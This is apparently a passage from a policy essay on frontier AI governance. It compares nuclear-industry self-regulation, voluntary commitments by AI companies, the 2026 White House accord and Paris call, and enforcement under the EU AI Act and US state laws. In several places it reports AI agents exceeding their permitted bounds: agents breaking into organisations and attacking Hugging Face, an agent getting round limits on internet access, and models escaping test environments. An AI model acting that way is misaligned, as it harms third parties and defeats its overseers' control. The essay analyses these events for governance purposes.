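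The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other operators to inspect each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years, and grade it from 1 to 5. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, which embarrasses the worst performers in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can shut them down, backs up both INPO and the insurer.

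Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, best illustrates how much the regulator mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management privately for years, but the owner didn't fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment, and its top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure worked much better after the NRC had acted. INPO's inspectors also deserve credit for identifying the management problems before the NRC stepped in.

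The industry's record improved greatly. James Ellis, then head of INPO, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and had none by 2010. These figures don't separate INPO's contribution from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and no plants stayed outside both systems to serve as a comparison. Rees relied on interviews and documents, which are good for explaining how pressure worked but can't show how many accidents INPO prevented.

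Competition was also much weaker. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to one with a worse reactor. State regulators often let utilities pass the cost of safety on to customers. In the delay game, this means that shipping alone brought little extra reward. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so an AI version of INPO would probably need stronger sanctions than the original.

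In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Authority is private, but federal law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join. It can fine or expel them, and a government commission supervises it. An AI body that copied only its committees and rulebook would lack the powers and oversight that make members comply.

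### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, who work on law and technology at the University of Pennsylvania, make one of the fullest arguments for governing AI mainly through voluntary private standards. They start from the premise that no form of governance is ideal, so we should compare standards with regulators as they really are. AI will need detailed specifications either way, and the important choice is who writes them. This is a reasonable starting point, but they mainly compare private standards with traditional regulation and pay much less attention to private standards that a regulator enforces. INPO's history suggests that this combination may be the strongest rival to their proposal.

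They also assume that competition selects better standards than officials do. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. When Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, got tired of the IETF's slow debates, he and others set up a separate body. Government choices have sometimes gone badly. The Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the police, turned out to have security flaws, and hardly anyone adopted it.

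These examples come from the format game or something close to it. People who bought Wi-Fi equipment enjoyed the speed themselves, but the people a safety standard protects are often not customers, so they can't reward a careful developer by buying its product. Mueller and Yoo concede part of this when they write that standards against algorithmic bias, for instance, may cost a company money without helping its short-term profits.

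Another argument for relying on companies is that they have the expertise. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in industry, which few governments could match, and different uses of AI require different knowledge. This is a strong argument for having companies' engineers draft the standards, but a weaker one for letting companies decide whether to comply. In the US nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations borrowed engineers from operators to inspect plants, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the power to shut plants down.

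The fourth premise is that private bodies can adapt faster than governments, because they can change course without a vote in parliament or a challenge in court. European lawmakers spent over a year on a draft AI Act built around single-purpose systems, then had to revise it when ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with far less computing. Mueller and Yoo admit that many private bodies are slow anyway, because the procedures that make a standard legitimate take time.

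They also warn, based on OSI, that a committee shouldn't standardise something before people have built it and seen what works. The warning applies to OpenAI's plan to measure progress towards fully autonomous research, which OpenAI says doesn't exist yet. It would be safer to standardise the records that developers keep of automated research today and leave any scale of progress provisional.

The last premise is that private standards cross borders more easily than laws do. A company can build one system for many countries, and engineers can agree when diplomats can't. But Mueller and Yoo accept that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet did, since an AI system can follow one country's rules without affecting systems elsewhere. Companies are therefore under less pressure to follow a shared AI standard without enforcement than they were to follow internet protocols.

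### Free riding and capture

Free riding is the objection that follows most directly from the delay game. A developer can benefit from the trust that other companies' safeguards create while saving money on its own. Mueller and Yoo treat this as a problem of voluntariness and rely mainly on the threat of regulation to solve it. They argue that companies have a reason to make private standards work because governments will impose stricter rules if those standards fail. They cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), who found that companies cut toxic emissions faster in US states with more members of environmental groups, where new regulation was presumably more likely.

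But the threat of a new law has to be large enough to deter a developer. If shipping early raises the chance of a new law by 20 percentage points, and the law would cost the developer 3, the expected penalty is only 0.6, which is too small to stop the developer from shipping early. A new law would also apply to the whole industry, including companies that followed the standard. In an industry with hundreds of companies, each might reasonably think that its own breach would make no difference. This is less of a problem at the frontier, where there are few developers and one bad incident can change the politics for all of them.

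Companies must also believe that the government will act, and that following the standard will make that action less likely. Hovenkamp (2026) writes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that President Trump appears not to want restraints on AI development because he fears losing ground to China. But in June his administration cut off access to two Anthropic models. That made intervention credible but did little to encourage compliance with any standard, because developers didn't know what would satisfy officials. According to Hyperdimensional, much of CAISI's staff was under a stop-work order for part of that period and couldn't talk to other agencies.

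Existing law also supports voluntary standards. Regulators can punish a company that falsely claims to follow one, and a court may treat a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care in a lawsuit, which could give even a developer that never joined a reason to comply. But lawsuits come after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove which model contributed to a cyber attack. Hovenkamp argues that if enforcement after the fact were effective, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write standards in advance for building materials, electrical products and the like.

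Industry capture means companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They could make a standard too weak to inconvenience them, or so expensive that smaller competitors can't meet it. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that OpenAI's proposals for federal law have the second problem, because a large laboratory already does everything they list while a small one would have to build a department to comply. The same could happen with a voluntary standard if big customers insisted on it. Altman wants standards to leave room for new competitors, but the September proposal has no procedure to ensure this.

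Mueller and Yoo reply that companies capture government agencies too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the companies that build on their models want different things. This is probably true of AI standards in general, but it is less reassuring for frontier safeguards, because the few companies with the relevant knowledge are also the ones that the standard would slow down.

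Better procedures could give smaller groups more say. Suppose civil society groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them object to a draft. Under the usual definition of consensus, the other 85% could still approve it after a genuine effort to answer the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants instead, and giving money and technical help to groups that can't afford to take part. They criticize ISO and IEC, which admit participants mainly through national bodies and charge 199 Swiss francs for a copy of their AI management standard.

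Such changes would probably produce a fairer standard, and perhaps a stricter one. A stricter standard costs more to follow, so developers gain more by ignoring it. Mueller and Yoo expect public anger to restrain a company that chooses a weak standard when a more legitimate one exists. That could work on a company with a public reputation to lose, but it would do little to restrain a developer few people have heard of, or one whose customers care only about the price and power of its model.

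## What voluntary AI commitments have achieved so far

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

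### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

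The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 items), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

| Item | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
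| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments name | 2 of 16 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

The items that every company satisfied required little of them. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, and all 16 got credit for the forum item because they had joined a consortium run by the US institute. Companies did much worse on items that would let the government see inside the company or give more power to staff who might delay a product. They did better at labelling AI-generated content. The eight companies with image or audio models averaged 83.9%, and many of them follow the same industry standard, Content Credentials. This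 is close to the format game, since a label is more useful if everybody's software can read it.

Protection against theft of a model's weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies had published no evidence of it. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible. The commitment has three items, and no company satisfied more than two, so the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

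A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have good security that it keeps private to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore probably understate what companies do to prevent theft. Scoring in other areas was generous. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments, so it is better evidence of what they disclosed than of the commitments' effects.

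These scores are almost two years old. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the US institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed too, so at least four companies, rather than two, would now get credit for sharing with the government. Rost nevertheless considers the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories the weakest in institutional design of the six arrangements he compared. He included them because they in practice govern the most capable systems.

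### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own threshold, a promise that the 2023 commitments did not include.

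METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories. The governments that had organised the process did little to press the others to publish theirs. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris summit's statement and reported that the draft failed to build on any of the commitments from earlier summits.

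The 12 companies included most of the leading American developers, so coverage was better than the count suggests. The contents of their frameworks were less impressive. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

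Those criteria were stricter than the promises made in Seoul, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. But the gaps matter for the promise to stop, because outsiders could hardly prove that a company broke it if the company never said precisely what would make it pause.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a summary of the model's tests and limits about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the voluntary AI safety commitments it had made in Seoul, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google said it was honouring them. The commitments required transparency but set no deadline for it, so both sides could defend their interpretation.

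The frameworks have become more important since then. California now requires the largest developers to publish one. Several companies have also revised theirs, though not always to make them stricter.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It said it would pause training more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

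This is developer A's reasoning in the delay game, and there is a serious case for it. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the careful company loses its influence over how others behave. A pledge that nobody expects a company to keep under pressure also has little value, so it may be more honest to state the condition openly.

But the exception applies when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for competition.

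OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies could weaken their promises without anyone else's consent by publishing a new document.

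### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then stopped some of their work later in the year, and no licence required them to.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outsiders, and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
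| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on internet access | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No end date given |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, until 28 August. Anthropic announced its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These were in addition to its six-week delay in training new models.

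News agencies gave different reasons for OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. An official order to stop would normally state its grounds, but when a company pauses voluntarily, the public has only the explanation the company chooses to give.

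These decisions show that companies sometimes hold back without waiting for their competitors, but they are weaker evidence that companies will show restraint when it is most needed. The first three pauses came after something had gone wrong, and they also protected the companies themselves, much as preventing accidents protected the chemical companies in Responsible Care. A harder test would be a very profitable model that was safe for its developer but dangerous to others.

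According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A good approval system would aim to do the same. But OpenAI designed the tests, interpreted the results, and can reverse its decision. A developer that ran easier tests would have found no problem to act on.

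The public also hears mainly about cases where a company held back. If another developer found a similar fault and released its model anyway, outsiders might never know, so nobody can work out how often companies hold back when they should.

OpenAI's pause may not have been entirely voluntary. By September it faced a Senate inquiry over Hugging Face and had seen the government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June, so it may have paused partly to avoid something worse. Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to delay those two models, and two months later it halted part of its work on its own judgement. It may have been right both times, but a government that relies on voluntary restraint has to hope that the company's judgement agrees with its own.

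### The White House accord

The newest American promise dates from 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

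1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The first layer covers training as well as release. This fills a gap in OpenAI's own governance framework and addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. The fourth layer should leave a record of what directors knew, which would help investigators after an accident.

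In substance, the accord resembles a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company planned to review its agents' logs every three months, an auditor could find that control working perfectly even if agents had been out of control for two months between reviews.

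Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they agree on what an auditor must examine, the third layer could become much more useful. Until then, each company picks its own auditor, and two audits may have little in common.

The Cato Institute welcomes the accord's flexibility, including the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. But it asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and what would happen to a new laboratory that had not signed, neither of which the accord specifies. Cato also worries that officials could punish a company with little justification, because the accord does not limit what they may do. Companies cannot tell what consequences a breach would have, apart from possible action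 by the Federal Trade Commission over broken public promises.

All six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues concluded from that experience that commitments should specify exactly what evidence would satisfy them, fit each company's role, and let the public verify the result. The accord does poorly on evidence and public verification. For example, Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing, which for these six would mean by the end of March 2027, but under the accord the auditors' findings go to a committee of the board.

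Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no compliance record yet.

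### The Paris call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November, President Macron of France brought together governments, companies and researchers, some by video. They agreed on the Paris call for AI safety and security, which covers more than the accord and includes promises from governments as well as companies.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, supporting testing by qualified independent evaluators, and building mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository.

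| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Evaluators test models, where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common standards | The companies develop them | Governments, researchers and developers develop them together |
| Shutdown | Not one of the four layers | Mechanisms for models within the developer's control |
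| Results | Go to a committee of the board | Non-sensitive findings become public |

The promise on testing has several loopholes. Besides the condition in the table, the evaluation must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives an institute two weeks with a model today could probably continue to do so without breaking the promise.

The shutdown promise is clearer, and engineers could check it by asking the company to demonstrate the mechanism. But the call does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism. OpenAI could already have turned off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't realise what they were doing. The promise also covers only models within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from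 such copies.

The passage closest to regulation commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This could be a strong promise in a country that has such standards and an authority to apply them, but it requires nothing where the government has adopted none. The call therefore leaves states the same choice as OpenAI's September proposal. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

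The signatories are more cautious about incidents. They see value in common classifications and timely warnings, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A company could agree to this without ever reporting an incident. Governments did promise secure channels for whistleblowers, which may prove more useful because an employee can reveal an incident that the company would rather hide.

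Published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch list names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups. According to the declaration, the call remains open and the list is changing.

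The wording differs too. All versions name areas where the participants want immediate results. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The difference may only be a late edit, but outsiders would need verification to find out whether a company was keeping the other three promises.

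BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the lack of an invitation does not explain why his government didn't sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the call. The text gives the International Network a role, but only four of the Network's ten members appear on the Dutch list of signatories: Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

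Critics focused on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up, because this approach "hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

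The record supports a milder version of his complaint. Companies acted on many of their 2023 and 2024 promises, especially the easy ones, but did worst on those that required giving outsiders access. The Paris call is a request for more such access, with no timetable or penalties. Both it and the accord are too recent to have a record. The repository could provide an early test, because anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies' results are missing.

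### What the United States and China agreed

Neither text binds China, whose developers are the most likely to release a powerful model outside these arrangements. The US and Chinese governments have dealt with AI in separate talks. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

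The American and Chinese accounts of the September summit differed in emphasis. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides also seemed to want different things from the talks, which matters more than the name. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open up its technology. A channel for warnings can work on those terms, but shared limits on development could not.

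The channel was still not operating by mid-November, and the governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would use that month's talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. Days before the leaders met, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

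Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In this American account, Bessent described the agreement in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would let a machine make many smaller decisions on its own. He mentioned no written text or way to check compliance, and in the reported remarks he did not say whether the incident channel had begun to work.

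A working channel between the two governments would be a modest but practical achievement. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing would need to learn quickly that it was an accident. A common scale of severity could help with that even if the two governments never agreed on how to regulate models. But the American government would first have to hear about the accident from the developer, and developers can be slow to report, as OpenAI was in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

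## Giving a standard legal force without a licence

A government can require a developer to test its models, report incidents or follow a published method, and still let it release a model without prior approval. The European Union's AI Act and several newer American state laws do this. The EU can presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the law, while California holds a developer to what it has said it will do.

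### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act states its requirements broadly. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act leaves standards to fill in what such phrases mean. A harmonised standard does this in six steps, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes:

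1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard and says which legal requirements it should cover. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, which share a technical committee.
2. Experts who have applied through their national standards bodies write the draft. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC consult their national members and publish the standard.
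4. The Commission checks the text against the Act.
5. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses to legal requirements.
6. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

The standard stays voluntary. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. The presumption is narrow, so a company with an excellent quality management system could still break the Act by selling an inaccurate product.

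Most providers of high-risk systems will do their own conformity assessment and won't need official permission to sell. But AI inside a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, will still need that certification. For biometric systems, a provider that applies harmonised standards in full can choose to assess itself, and one that doesn't must go to an independent body. Being able to avoid an outside check gives these companies a strong reason to follow the standards.

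The Act has one harmonised standard so far. EN 18286 covers how a company that provides AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it.

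The Commission made its request in May 2023, so the first standard took almost three and a half years. The request covered ten areas, including human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission later extended the deadline, but sources differ on the new date. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. The remaining standards are late on either date. The drafts on risk management and logging only went out to national members for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) respectively.

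The delay also held up the law, as can happen when a legislature relies on an unfinished standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

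An existing international standard doesn't necessarily save time. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for EN 18286. A European standard may also lack the presumption. ETSI, another European standards organisation, has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI, with 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Companies can use them, but following a standard does not legally prove compliance until the Commission cites it under the Act. Anyone who wants OpenAI's proposed standards to carry the presumption in Europe would have to write them with the Act's duties in mind.

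### The rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act covers frontier models in a separate part on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The risks include loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

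No harmonised standard covers these duties, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts wrote and published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, although it does not give the presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still meet the duties and show how it does so.

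Under the safety chapter, developers write a framework and, for each model, send a report to the Commission's AI Office by about the time of release. They must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company into four jobs: overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The company must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

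This resembles the internal team, auditor and board committee in the White House accord, except that a regulator can require companies to show that they exist. The wording of Commitment 8 is still open to dispute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, uses several methods of legal interpretation to work out its meaning and adds a checklist for companies.

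A developer sends its report and can then release its model without waiting for a reply or needing anyone's approval. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines.

The European Commission can get much more access to models than the national institutes get by agreement. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Officials may demand all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert had a contract with any developer in the previous year.

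If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests. A developer can instead offer voluntary commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding on that developer.

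If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power differs from an approval requirement because the developer can release the model unless officials act in time. It is weaker even than the 30-day wait before American drug trials, since the developer doesn't have to pause while officials read its report.

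The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. In the earlier example of a skipped safety test, only a fine of more than $2.5 billion would deter the developer. A 3% fine could reach that amount only for a company with turnover above about $83 billion. Losing access to the European market would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

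### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began with formal requests for information, the first of which the AI Office sent on 29 August. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office was also getting 38 more staff, and the Commission had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

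OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission was asking developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

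In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. It had not yet fined a developer under these rules or taken a model off the market. The Commission can use compulsory questions to ask about matters the companies left out of their voluntary answers, but nobody outside the case can yet tell whether doing so produced anything new.

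The case against the two companies may fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. The Commission can point out that the duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies can answer that the duty only begins once that particular model is on the market.

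Even if the Commission wins, its argument depends on the model having escaped. An inspector who found badly isolated agents at a laboratory a week before they escaped would find it harder to say which rule the laboratory had broken. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not market it, but the Act leaves the first decision on whether to market it with the company.

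### State laws in America

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also do not require a licence. They set a higher training-compute threshold than the EU does, so they cover fewer models, and they require less of developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Much the same | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
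| Threshold | 10^26 calculations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | The same two figures | 10^25 calculations, or a Commission decision |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
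| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

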